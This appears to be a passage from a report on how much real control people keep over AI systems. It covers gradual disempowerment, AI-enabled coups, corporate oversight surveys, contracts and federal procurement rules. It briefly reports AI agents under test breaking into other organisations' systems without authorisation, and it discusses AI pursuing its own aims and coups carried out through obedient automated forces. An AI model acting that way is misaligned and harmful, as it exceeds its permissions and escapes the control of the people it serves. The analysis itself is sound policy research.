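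Human staffs also leave out options, sometimes deliberately. A commander can sometimes learn what is missing by asking a junior officer who disagreed. With an AI tool, the commander would have to ask for the rejected plans and the reasons for rejecting them, or get proposals from people who haven't seen the tool's list. The commander could also have several AI models generate competing plans, as Drexler suggests, although models with similar training might miss the same things. Experiments are needed to find out how much AI-written options narrow commanders' choices.

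### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument about competition from individual organisations to whole societies. They think economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people act deliberately, such as by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. Companies, for example, need people both to make products and to buy them. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

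Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and fight. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the need for educated workers and motivated soldiers has encouraged states to provide schools and extend political rights. They contrast these states with "rentier states", which depend more on revenue from sources such as oil than on their citizens. Such governments can act more independently of the public and use the money to keep elites and the army loyal.

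Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken this dependence even if no AI system tries to seize power. Companies that keep strict human oversight fall behind competitors that delegate more to AI. As AI replaces workers, wages become a smaller part of the economy, and governments collect more of their revenue from AI profits. Companies can use their wealth to lobby against rules that would keep people in their roles. Police forces and government departments also need fewer people, so citizens and officials have less power to resist by refusing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not stop this, because the organisations using them would still face the same incentives.

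If this is right, human approval could remain in every organisation and still protect people much less than it does now. Kulveit and colleagues describe a government in which politicians formally make the decisions but increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Officials who review the systems' reasoning may need more AI to understand it.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such accounts include only feedback that makes the danger worse. He argues that they underestimate political conflict and people's ability to organise against changes they dislike. People also act on what they expect to happen. Customers who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money, even if its finances are sound. Similarly, employees and voters who expect AI to take away their influence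 may resist while they still have it.

This is a serious objection, though Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that companies would use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which would make coordination harder. Jedlička aims to widen the range of plausible futures, so he doesn't need to show that resistance would succeed. Its success would depend largely on timing. A strike by claims handlers would harm an insurer that needs them, but it may have little effect once AI can do their work.

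The historical link between needing people and treating them well is also weaker than the argument suggests. Slave owners needed labour and used violence to get it. Norway earns a great deal from oil but is still a democracy, probably in part because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. If laws and political habits can survive when a government depends less on its citizens, they might also survive automation. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that even a rich oil state still needs human officials and soldiers, so no existing country shows what happens when a government needs neither.

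Another difficulty is that AI companies and armed forces would still have human owners and leaders. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay wealthy through ownership or government payments, but think those people could lose influence over how the economy develops. It may make little difference to employees whether the power they lose goes to an AI system or to the person who commands it.

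### Employees who can refuse

Leaders depend on people who can disobey them. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, a short book about AI and democracy, calls this an implicit guardrail, a limit on power that comes from how organisations work, whatever the law says. Employees can quit, refuse an order or report wrongdoing to the press, and leaders who fear this may never give the order. Large conspiracies are also hard to maintain because each additional member might expose them.

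Fisher's best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who reported an apparent American missile attack as a false alarm in 1983 while on duty at an early-warning centre. Fisher writes that Petrov refused to launch nuclear weapons, but Petrov didn't control the missiles. His judgement affected what his superiors believed and therefore what they might have done. Software that passed every alarm to his superiors would have removed this check, even if Soviet leaders had kept the final decision.

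Leaders may see employees' independence as a defect. Fisher notes that staff may pursue promotion instead of the company's interests, or treat a competitor kindly because they might work there one day. Kulveit and colleagues list greater control as one of governments' reasons for adopting AI. An AI system that works as intended doesn't take bribes, build up its own power or challenge orders because of personal convictions.

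Some of leaders' reasons for limiting their employees' discretion are good. A minister may want the same benefit rules to apply in every town, and an official who refuses to follow them may be acting from prejudice rather than conscience. But a tool that stops officials from favouring their friends can also stop them from protecting someone the rules treat unjustly.

Fisher uses a short story to show a realistic way that leaders might weaken a check without removing it. In the story, AI companies employ researchers to review the improvements that an AI system makes to itself. The companies come to see them as a security risk, because any of them could take valuable discoveries to a competitor. Dismissing them might produce whistleblowers and attract government scrutiny, so the companies show each researcher only a narrow part of the work and let fewer and fewer people see the most important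 parts. This also makes development faster. The researchers keep their jobs and formal role but no longer have the information they need for meaningful control.

The danger is greatest when the employees carry weapons. Tom Davidson of the Forethought Institute wrote a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. In an interview on the AXRP podcast, *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), he distinguishes military coups, in which part of the armed forces seizes power, from executive coups, in which a head of state gradually removes the limits on their own power. Executive coups normally require help from many people, so leaders have to justify their actions well enough to keep that help. Davidson says American military personnel are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, which makes it very hard for a president to recruit them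 for a coup.

Those expectations matter because a refusal is safer and more effective when others refuse too. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh argues that coups succeed when soldiers believe that success is inevitable. Plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have the army's support. If nobody contradicts them, even soldiers who dislike the plotters may go along, since each assumes that the others already have.

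Even a successful coup may not last without wider cooperation. Davidson mentions one in Ghana, where dissatisfaction throughout society eventually led the military rulers to hand power back to a more democratic government. An AI system that could replace uncooperative workers and officials would weaken that check, and robots that could replace soldiers would weaken the check inside the army. Davidson says it might be legal under current law to program these robots simply to obey the head of state. A coup could succeed even if only 10% of the robots helped and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, so a robot that only refuses to take part is a weaker safeguard than a soldier who would help to stop the coup.

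But leaders also have reasons to fear obedient machines. A president with an automated army depends on the people who write its software, control its passwords and install its updates. One of them could secretly program the robots to obey someone else. A chief executive who replaces department heads with AI agents may worry that a rival executive or the vendor can change the agents' instructions. The AI systems might also pursue aims of their own, and a leader who has used them to bypass staff will find it hard to rely on those staff to check them.

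Others may want to preserve employees' ability to refuse orders. A company's directors may value staff who would warn them about a dishonest chief executive, and a legislature may require human soldiers for the same reason. The organisation's demands on its suppliers therefore depend on who writes the specification.

A frightened leader might still choose a different kind of human control. Rulers who distrust their armies have often created rival security services to watch one another, and a ruler with automated forces could similarly divide access to them among several loyal officers. Those officers might have enough information and authority to stop a system that malfunctioned or began acting against the ruler. But they would use that power to protect the ruler, and an ordinary soldier who objected to an order would be no better able to refuse it.

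## What companies say they want and what they sign

Large companies say in surveys that they want people to check what AI agents do, but the kind of checking they most often describe lets an agent do a great deal before anyone looks. In spring 2026 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG asked 204 executives and business leaders in the United States, all at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1bn, how they would manage the risks of agents over the next six to twelve months. The most common answer in KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), from 52%, was a "human-in-the-loop" model in which a person "validates outputs but does not oversee each agentic action or decision".

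KPMG's wording is looser than the usual meaning of a human in the loop. Suppose an agent handling a complaint about an unpaid bill searches the customer's records, suspends the account and writes to a debt collector, then gives an employee a summary to validate. The employee can stop the letter if it counts as an "output", but if only the summary counts, the employee sees the summary after the harm is done. A company could choose the same survey answer in either case. Deloitte, another large consultancy, uses "in the loop" in a third sense, for people and AI passing work back and forth.

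### Stronger and weaker answers

The wording matters because executives respond differently to the two versions. In the third quarter of 2025, KPMG (2025) reported them separately, and leaders could choose more than one answer. According to CIO Dive, the sample was 130 leaders at American organisations of the same size.

| What leaders said their companies would do | Share | What an agent could still do without a person |
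|---|---|---|
| Require human-in-the-loop oversight because they were not yet comfortable with autonomous agents | 61% (autumn 2025) | Very little, if oversight means approval |
| Validate outputs without overseeing each action | 42% (autumn 2025), 57% and 52% (first and second quarters of 2026) | Any step that the company doesn't count as an output |
| Keep agents away from sensitive data unless a person oversees them | 63% (autumn 2025) | Anything that needs no sensitive data |
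| Bar autonomous decisions in high-risk uses | 43% (first quarter of 2026), 49% (third quarter) | Anything outside the uses the company has listed |

Validating outputs became the leading answer in the first quarter of 2026 and remained so in the second. If KPMG still offered the stronger answer, fewer leaders were choosing it than before, which would suggest that companies had grown more willing to let agents act between checks. If KPMG had dropped it, the figures are not evidence of that change. The fall from 57% to 52% also means little, because chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to nine points between random samples of this size.

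KPMG's press release on its first-quarter result makes human validation sound stricter and more widely adopted than its slides for the same quarter do. The release, *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026), announced that 63% of leaders now required human validation of agents' outputs, up from 22% a year earlier. The slides give 57%, describe an approach for the following six to twelve months, and specify that nobody oversees each action.

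Leaders in the second-quarter survey also reported what leads their companies to override an AI system. The possible triggers included a conflict with the law, a low confidence score, and a business judgement that differs from the AI's recommendation. Fewer than half of the leaders chose any given trigger, including a manager's disagreement, and at least 29% said that overrides happened case by case, without formal criteria. This leaves the reviewer's authority unclear. Competence is also a problem, as 43% named the skills needed for human oversight among their biggest difficulties in deploying agents.

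Two-thirds of leaders placed accountability for AI-informed decisions with the chief executive, an executive committee or another named top executive, while 14% placed it with the head of a business unit. Being accountable gives top executives a reason to want good checks, but the employee who validates the AI's output may be several levels below them.

### Importance is not the same as control

Deloitte's 2026 *Global Human Capital Trends* survey, conducted with the research firm Oxford Economics, covered more than 9,000 business and human resources leaders in 89 countries. Of these, 64% considered the issue of AI and decision-making very important to their organisation's current success, but only 5% thought they were leading the way on it. Among executives, 60% said they regularly used AI to support their decisions.

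The 64% figure doesn't measure support for human control, because executives would call the subject very important whether they wanted AI to take over half the company's decisions or wanted to protect the judgement of experienced staff. The 5% figure is more useful, though respondents were rating themselves. It suggests that very few organisations feel they have worked out how to divide decisions between people and machines, even though most executives already use AI to make them.

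For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people at all levels of their organisations in May and June. Of those at organisations with revenue above $1bn, 40% reported that their employers were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

They also asked whether the organisation had "determined how and when model outputs need a human in the loop". People at "high performers" were more likely to say yes. This group, about 6% of the sample, attributed at least 5% of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes to AI and said that its value was significant. They were also more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most parts of the business.

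This gives Lee's side of the argument some support. If human review mainly held companies back, the heaviest users of agents would probably be the least interested in deciding where people should check them. But the group contained only 92 respondents, who estimated AI's contribution to earnings themselves, and a well-run company with plenty of money might do both things for unrelated reasons. The question also measures only whether a company has made a rule, so a company that decided a person should check one output in a thousand could truthfully answer yes.

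### What employees want

Employees see a larger role for people than AI experts consider necessary. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers to rate 844 computer-based tasks in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. They also asked 52 AI experts to rate the same tasks. The scale runs from H1, where the agent does the task alone, through H3, an equal partnership, to H5, where the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

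Workers chose a higher level than the experts on 47.5% of tasks, the same level on 26.9%, and a lower level on about a quarter. Equal partnership was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only occupation that mostly chose H5, so even people with jobs to protect rarely insisted that a person stay involved throughout.

Shao and colleagues present these ratings as the level of involvement workers desire, but they asked workers how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively". A worker might think a tedious task needs a lot of human attention and wish it didn't. Collaboration also differs from control. An employee who spends all day correcting an AI system's drafts is heavily involved but may have no power to reject the result. A bank manager who spends ten minutes reading a finished loan file and can refuse the loan has a great deal of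 control despite being little involved.

Workers also rated how much they wanted AI to do each task entirely for them. The average rating was above the midpoint of the scale for 46.1% of tasks, and the most common reason was to free time for more valuable work. Workers were somewhat less willing to hand over tasks if they enjoyed them or might lose their jobs if AI did them. When they described how they imagined using AI, 28% expressed fears or other negative feelings. Of these, 45% distrusted its accuracy or reliability and 23% feared being replaced. Some of the demand for human involvement therefore comes from a belief that AI makes mistakes, so that demand might fall if AI made fewer.

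These workers don't choose their employers' software, but they can make it harder to introduce. In its second-quarter survey, KPMG put employee resistance to agents at 20%, up from 5% a quarter earlier. Extra workload or complexity rose from 28% to 51% as a cause of that resistance, and more human review could make this problem worse. Executives and senior managers are the most likely to decide that a person must check everything, but they are less likely to feel the strain of doing it. Among people who used AI, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 47% of middle managers and junior staff reported at least one strain from it, such as mental fatigue or too much AI output to deal with, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers.

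### Why a survey answer is cheap

An executive gives up nothing by endorsing human oversight in a survey, so researchers would learn more by asking what executives would sacrifice for it. For example, they could ask whether an executive would pay $400,000 a year more, and let customers wait two days longer, for a claims tool that cannot refuse a claim until an employee has read the file. Some would still say yes, and their answers would show how much they value human control.

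Another survey suggests how weak a commitment to approval can be. Gulf News' *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* reports that 72% of senior data executives said they would approve critical decisions by AI agents even if they could not review the reasons. Only 19% always required an agent to show its work, and only 11% thought autonomous agents were ready for sensitive areas such as hiring and regulatory compliance. Executives who approved decisions without seeing the reasons would have only nominal control unless they had other evidence. The newspaper's account should be treated cautiously because it also gives 72% as the share of executives who do not insist on explanations, which is slightly different.

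The software company Zapier reports that 85% of executives say their companies have some human approval or oversight of AI-powered work. That figure includes the 30% whose companies let AI work autonomously on most tasks and intervene only when the stakes are high. And 49% said they personally trusted AI to make most decisions without human review. These answers are compatible with executives wanting people in charge of the few decisions that matter most, as Lee predicts. But they could also come from executives who doubt they need the approval step they have.

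Companies' use of AI agents doesn't closely follow their trust in them either. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries, commissioned by the software company SAS. Nearly 90% said that agents played some part in decisions at their organisations, but only 66% said they trusted such systems.

Most of these figures come from firms with a commercial interest in the subject. Consultancies advise clients on AI governance, so they benefit when executives worry about falling behind and when a survey links spending on governance to higher profits. Zapier sells automation. Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, advises leaders to adopt "a clear framework" for deciding what to automate and what to leave to people. These interests may affect which questions the sponsors ask and which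 answers they put in the headline, though they don't make the figures false.

A case study from the CIPD, a British professional body for human resources, shows how this can happen inside a company. A large employer introduced an AI writing assistant, and the vendor surveyed staff on matters such as whether the tool made their work more enjoyable. Researchers from the Institute for the Future of Work designed a second survey, but the employer removed questions about autonomy, mastery and job demands because it considered them irrelevant and worried that a longer survey would get fewer responses. Those questions could have shown whether the tool was changing how much control employees had over their work.

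### Rules that companies make for themselves

The best survey evidence for the claim is KPMG's finding, in its results for the third quarter of 2026, that 49% of organisations had defined high-risk scenarios in which AI may not make decisions autonomously. These organisations apparently not only approve of human control but have decided where to require it. However, they are still only about half of the total after several years of public discussion about the risks, and an organisation could satisfy such a prohibition by having an employee nominally approve the AI's decisions.

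Some companies keep people in charge by not using agents for important work. Fortune (2025), reporting on a Harvard Business Review survey, says executives tend to keep agents away from customers and business-critical work. The main obstacles to wider use included cybersecurity and privacy concerns, cited by 31%, and the quality of data and outputs, cited by 23%. Avoiding agents preserves human control for now, but it creates no demand for tools that support that control. Once agents become more reliable and secure, these companies may start using them for important work without having decided what their employees should control.

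Companies also need systems that detect when agents break written rules, and these take much longer to build than the rules take to write. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) found that about 80% of the organisations it surveyed lacked mature governance for agents. Such governance would include clear boundaries between decisions an agent may make alone and those that need approval, systems that monitor agents as they work, and records of what they did. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organisations and found that only around a third reached the third of four levels of maturity in governing agents. Organisations with a clearly responsible person or team scored 2.6 on average, compared with 1.8 for those without one.

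These internal rules vary in what they control. Deloitte describes ethics boards at IBM that review high-impact uses of AI. The employer in the CIPD case study had a similar board, which decided on high-risk uses and recorded them in a risk register, while team leaders could approve low-risk tools. Boards like these decide whether a tool is used. After approving a tool for ranking job applicants, the board members do not see the applicants, and recruiters may have a lot of control over individual cases or almost none.

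Liberty Mutual, an American insurer, comes closer to the tactical level. Its claims adjusters can use AI to explore scenarios and can override its suggestions. One leader told MIT Sloan Management Review that the real question was "Who gets to disagree with it, and how fast?" This is a good question for any supplier because it covers both authority and time. An outsider would still need to know how often adjusters disagree with the AI, whether their decisions stand, and what their managers say when they do disagree.

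The software company Atlassian regularly revisits which tasks AI should handle and where people need to step in. That flexibility is sensible when the technology changes every few months, but Atlassian may next year give AI a decision it reserves for people today, without needing the agreement of any customer, employee or court.

Workday proposes rules with three levels of human control. AI can handle high-volume, low-impact tasks largely alone if errors are reversible. For tasks that need more judgement or context, AI suggests an action and a person approves it. For decisions with a serious effect on people, money or legal risk, a person makes the final choice and AI provides only one input. In Workday's example, AI may screen job candidates but not reject them by itself.

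Even under this rule, most applicants can be rejected without anyone reading their applications. Suppose 500 people apply for a job, the tool ranks them, and the recruiter reads the first 20 applications and hires someone. The recruiter has formally rejected the other 499 applicants, but rejected 480 of them on the ranking alone. To protect those applicants, a rule would have to require the recruiter to read some of the low-ranked applications, or every application the tool ranked with low confidence, and allow enough time to do so.

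### What a contract could require

A contract is harder to change than an internal policy because the other side has to agree. But companies rarely publish the contracts they negotiate with software suppliers, so outsiders usually rely on policies, marketing and surveys, which are weaker evidence of whether a buyer insisted on human control.

The wording would make a large difference. In an invented example, an insurer could write either of these clauses into a contract for a claims tool:

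- "The Supplier shall provide human-in-the-loop functionality."
- "The system shall not send a refusal until an authorised employee has opened the claimant's file and recorded a decision. If the employee rejects the recommendation, the employee's decision takes effect."

The supplier could satisfy the first clause with a single button. The second requires the tool to show the evidence and carry out the employee's decision, which gives the employee information and some authority. The supplier can't promise the employee enough time to read the file, or protection from a manager who dislikes overrides, because the insurer controls staffing, training and promotion. Even a strong clause in a purchase contract can therefore secure only some of the conditions for meaningful control, and the insurer would have to put the rest in a staffing plan or an agreement with its employees.

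An AI tool may ask for approval before it sends money or deletes a file. If an administrator can turn this off for the whole company, buying the tool shows only that the company wanted the option of requiring approval. A company that wanted to keep the approval step could ask for a version in which turning it off requires two senior people and leaves a permanent record.

Contracts also affect demand through how they divide losses. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability, often at an amount linked to the fees. If the cap is $200,000 and a faulty tool causes a loss of $5m, the buyer bears $4.8m and has a strong reason to check the tool's work. If the supplier accepted the whole loss, the buyer would have less reason to check, and the supplier might insist on a clause requiring human approval. That clause could improve decisions, or it could just let the supplier argue after an accident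 that the buyer's employee approved the mistake. In the contract, it would look like the buyer's demand for human control even though the supplier had asked for it.

Some buyers now avoid part of this negotiation. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. These organisations don't need a supplier to agree to an approval step, but they also have no supplier contract that protects it. Whether employees can stop a decision depends on the company's own developers and the managers who instruct them.

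### Insurance and labour agreements

Insurers could influence companies more than suppliers do. According to Deloitte, one difficulty of using AI in decisions is that insurers do not want to cover companies' use of it, because the possible losses are so large and unpredictable. A company without cover bears more of its own losses, so human review is worth more to it. In the earlier factory example, review cost $190,000 and saved $1m on average. If insurance paid 80% of the loss, the company's saving would fall to $200,000, barely more than the cost of review.

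An insurance exclusion doesn't require a company to have employees review decisions. The company might instead buy better software, avoid the activity or accept the risk. An insurer that paid only if an employee had approved the decision would create direct demand for approval, but companies might then collect approvals mainly as evidence for claims. To reward meaningful control, the insurer would have to check reviewers' workloads and how they handle errors planted to test them, as well as their signatures.

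Employees' representatives could bargain for the time, information and authority that suppliers can't provide. A union, or a works council (a body elected by staff to represent them), might ask for a maximum number of cases per shift, access to the evidence behind each recommendation, and a promise that nobody will be punished for overriding the system. But representatives also want to protect jobs, and a rule that a person must approve every case saves jobs even if that person has nothing useful to check.

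The employer in the CIPD case study gave its employees no part in its decisions about AI, and human resources staff sat on its governance board only as advisers. Some members of the company's working group thought the board paid too much attention to technical risks and too little to the effects on people. One said that a couple of automations had already led to redundancy consultations and that the company had started talking to the affected staff too late. An organisation like this may demand a great deal of control over its AI systems to protect its data and reputation while doing little to support individual employees' judgement.

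### After the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents that leading developers were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems without authorisation. Business customers' answers to KPMG nevertheless became mostly less cautious. Between the second and third quarters, the share of organisations building, testing or deploying agents rose from 53% to 62%, and the share of leaders confident that they could manage AI's risks at scale rose from 57% to 73%. The share with prohibitions on autonomous decisions was also higher than in the first quarter, but only by six percentage points, a small difference for surveys of this kind.

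KPMG does not connect any of these changes with the incidents, and survey answers cannot show whether a particular customer renegotiated its contract. KPMG associates the rise in confidence with cost reviews, usage budgets and monitoring dashboards. A dashboard could help someone notice an agent behaving strangely, and a budget might stop one that used too much computing power, but an agent can do serious damage without using much. If these measures made executives more confident, their confidence depends more on watching and limiting agents than on giving employees the power to approve agents' actions.

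### Banks, hospitals and less regulated companies

Banks have been slower than technology companies to deploy agents. KPMG surveyed 100 leaders in each industry in the first quarter of 2026 and found that 80% of technology companies had deployed agents, compared with 47% of banks. This is roughly what Lee's argument predicts for an industry where regulators step in after a serious mistake. But technology companies also have different work for agents. Tinkoff and colleagues found that technology respondents were much more likely than others to report using agents in software engineering, where tests catch many errors and programmers can often undo a bad change.

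Regulation doesn't fully explain how well companies control AI either. In McKinsey's survey of AI governance, financial services scored above most other sectors, but so did technology, media and telecommunications. Companies that build software may have better governance because they have more people who understand the systems. Respondents also said some regulatory frameworks had less influence on them than before.

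A bank and a lightly regulated company might still buy different tools, as an invented example shows. A bank's AI system recommends refusing a loan to a small business, and an online marketplace's system recommends closing the account of a seller who earns her living there. Both are high-impact decisions for the person affected. Suppose 5% of the recommendations are wrong, a reviewer catches 40% of the errors, and each review costs $15. If a wrongful refusal costs the bank $5,000 in complaints, compensation and trouble with its regulator, each review saves it $100 on average. If a wrongful closure costs the marketplace only $300 in commission, because other sellers take over most of the sales, each review saves it $6, which is less than the review costs. The bank has a reason to ask its supplier for an approval step with the evidence attached, while the marketplace would do better with a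 cheap appeals form.

A hospital has even stronger reasons to keep a doctor in charge, since a mistake can kill a patient and put the doctor's own licence at risk. Keeping a doctor in charge protects the doctor's authority but not necessarily their competence. The problems that Deloitte says organisations already encounter include a hospital tool that warns clinicians about a patient's condition and speeds up treatment, but makes them worse at spotting what the tool was not trained to detect. A hospital with such a tool could require a human decision in every case, but those decisions could gradually become less useful.

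Location may matter as much as industry. In a survey of 2,110 leaders in 20 countries, KPMG found that American organisations leaned towards collaboration between people and AI, European ones put people first, and those in Asia and the Pacific were more likely to build their operations around agents. KPMG suggests that regulation and workforce differences help explain these patterns. If so, part of European buyers' apparent preference for human control may be a response to existing legal requirements.

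## What the law and public purchasing rules require

Public bodies reveal more than companies about what they ask suppliers for, because they publish many of their purchasing rules and tenders (invitations to suppliers to bid). A principle such as human accountability does little for a caseworker until someone turns it into requirements that a supplier can price and an official can check. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) explains how a public buyer could do this, and argues that the supplier will decide how people work with an AI system if the buyer doesn't specify it.

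Purchasing requirements for AI tools cover explanations, human oversight and control, users' competence and mental workload, records of who did what, and limits on how the system may change after purchase. A buyer can make a requirement mandatory, which excludes products that fail it, or give more points to products that meet it better. The buyer can also refuse to accept delivery until the system passes a test.

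### From a principle to a contract clause

Abbasi and colleagues give the example of a case-handling system that lets a human operator override every AI recommendation and logs both the recommendation and the final decision. Suppose a city wants such a system for 30,000 housing benefit claims a year. The stages come from Abbasi and colleagues, though the city and its figures are invented.

1. **Needs assessment.** The city decides where people must keep control before it decides what to automate. It lets software check that forms are complete, but wants a caseworker to decide whether to refuse a claim, because a family could lose its home.
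2. **Tender.** The city writes the override and the log into the tender as mandatory requirements.
3. **Evaluation.** Bidders demonstrate their products. One lets a caseworker reject a recommendation with a click and a short reason, while another demands a long form and a supervisor's approval. Both meet the mandatory requirement, so the city needs to award points for ease of use to tell them apart.
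4. **Contract.** The winning vendor agrees to provide both functions and to notify the city before an update changes either of them.
5. **Acceptance test.** Caseworkers try the system on 100 realistic claims, ten of which have wrong recommendations. The city follows each rejection through to the payment system to check that the family would get its money.
6. **Monitoring.** The city audits the log and repeats the test after major updates.

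The clause itself secures only part of what a caseworker needs for meaningful control.

| Condition | What the override-and-log clause secures | Wording that would add the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The recommendation | The system shows the claimant's documents and the main reasons for the recommendation |
| Time | Nothing | The system gives each caseworker no more than 35 claims a day |
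| Competence | Nothing | Nobody receives a login before completing training that includes wrong recommendations |
| Authority | A way to reject a recommendation | The caseworker's decision takes effect, and managers may not penalise overrides made in good faith |

The clause says a caseworker "can" override every recommendation, but it doesn't require anyone to look at a claim. The system could send a refusal letter immediately and leave the caseworker to reverse it later. To put a human in the loop, the city would have to add that no refusal may go out until a caseworker approves it.

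A low override rate doesn't show how carefully caseworkers read the claims. The log would be more useful if it also recorded when they opened the documents. If they never opened the documents in 24,000 cases, they almost certainly had only nominal control of those decisions.

Abbasi and colleagues recognise that oversight can be technically present but unusable, for instance because the interface is poor or there is too little time. A buyer who used all their categories would therefore ask for much more than the example does. But they derived the categories from earlier literature and have not tested them in a real purchase. Their paper shows what buyers could ask for, but not whether buyers do ask for it or whether the clauses work.

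*The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes that cities' contracts state which decisions a tool may inform, which it must not determine, and when the city may pause the system or return to an earlier version. An override button would not easily satisfy a ban on determining the outcome. The city would still need a way to detect breaches, because caseworkers who accept every recommendation after a glance are letting the tool determine the outcome.

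### How cities buy AI

Much of the AI that American cities use never goes through these stages. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven cities, mostly from technology departments, between December 2023 and June 2024. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers grouped the employees' answers by theme and compared them with the cities' purchasing handbooks, contract templates and AI policies.

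A formal purchase in these cities resembles the one above. In one city, ten employees score each bid from 1 to 15 on several criteria and invite the best bidders to demonstrate their products. But Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities most often acquire AI in other ways. Employees sign up for free services, accept donated software, or pay with a government card when the price is too low to require a formal tender. Cities also join contracts that another government has already negotiated. They then often accept the vendor's existing terms, so they have no opportunity to add an override clause.

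Price limits make less sense for AI than for office furniture, where a small purchase is usually a small risk. A cheap chatbot subscription could help a caseworker decide hundreds of claims. Vendors also add AI to software that a city already uses. Several employees said they struggled to turn these features off, and some vendors refused to let cities opt out.

Formal negotiations don't always help either. Vendors refused to tell cities how accurate their systems were for different groups of people, or whether they would train models on the cities' data. Some cities had to sign a contract before they could try the system, and several employees regretted the contract terms after harm came to light. One city's contract included vendor support, but only for five phone calls.

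In the study, an employee called Rebecca rejected a product because its vendor would not share basic information about its performance. She could do this because her city required an AI review before any purchase. Reviewers in other cities could not stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards.

Three of the seven cities had changed their purchasing process for AI. The GovAI Coalition, a group of local governments, offered contract terms that cities could use to require vendors to plan for and repair AI failures and to let the city monitor performance. The requests that Johnson and colleagues describe mostly concern data, accuracy and unwanted features. These requests help a city oversee the vendor, but they give an individual caseworker little power to reject an AI recommendation.

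The study covers only nineteen people in seven cities that the researchers found through their own contacts, so it cannot show how common any of this is. Counting the override, workload and suspension clauses in several hundred published tenders would provide stronger evidence.

### What American federal agencies must do

The US federal government is a very large buyer and writes its own purchasing rules. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, set out the main duties in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). These duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, health, safety, or access to jobs and public benefits.

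For each high-impact use, an agency must test the system beforehand, assess its likely effects, monitor its performance, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate, and let users and the public comment. An agency that doesn't comply must stop using the system. The oversight rule requires "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases" but doesn't define "suitable". The required training covers part of the competence operators need, but none of the requirements sets a minimum time to spend on each case or protects an employee who overrides the system.

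OMB also accepts that human approval is sometimes impractical, such as when a safety mechanism must act immediately to prevent harm. In those cases, an agency must choose another form of oversight.

OMB's companion memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), brings these duties into contracts. It covers contracts that agencies put out to tender from the end of September 2025, and older contracts that they extend after that date. These contracts must ensure compliance with the practices for high-impact AI and allow agencies to evaluate the system regularly. Agencies that run independent evaluations must use their own test data, which the vendor shouldn't be able to see. An agency could use its evaluations to find out whether employees notice wrong recommendations, but the memorandum doesn't require it to.

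Agencies have one way to avoid the duties through the definition of high-impact AI. They must presume that AI used in federal hiring is high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for the decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews its output, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

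This is consistent with M-25-21 if the official really forms an independent judgement, because the AI is then only one influence among others. But M-25-21 also warns that AI may be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. The danger is that an agency could cite a reviewer's presence as a reason to skip the testing, training and monitoring that might show whether the reviewer has any real influence.

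Small, short pilot programmes don't have to follow the practices in full, and the memorandum doesn't cover national security systems. An agency's chief AI officer may also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must give written reasons, report the waiver to OMB and renew it every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

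The effect of waivers depends on how readily agencies grant them. The National Archives allows them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. By contrast, FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its bans on particular uses.

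### Compliance so far

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to adopt the practices or stop using the AI. FedScoop, a news site about government technology, contacted 28 agencies and found that some had complied, some had changed how they classified their systems, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs said it had complied for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, including help with reading breast exams. The department had withdrawn four others from use. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its published list showed that nobody had completed the independent review.

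The rules evidently had some effect, since the Department of Labor also paused or ended any use of AI that did not meet them. But most of this evidence comes from the agencies themselves, and an agency can truthfully report that it has a human oversight process without knowing whether its reviewers catch mistakes.

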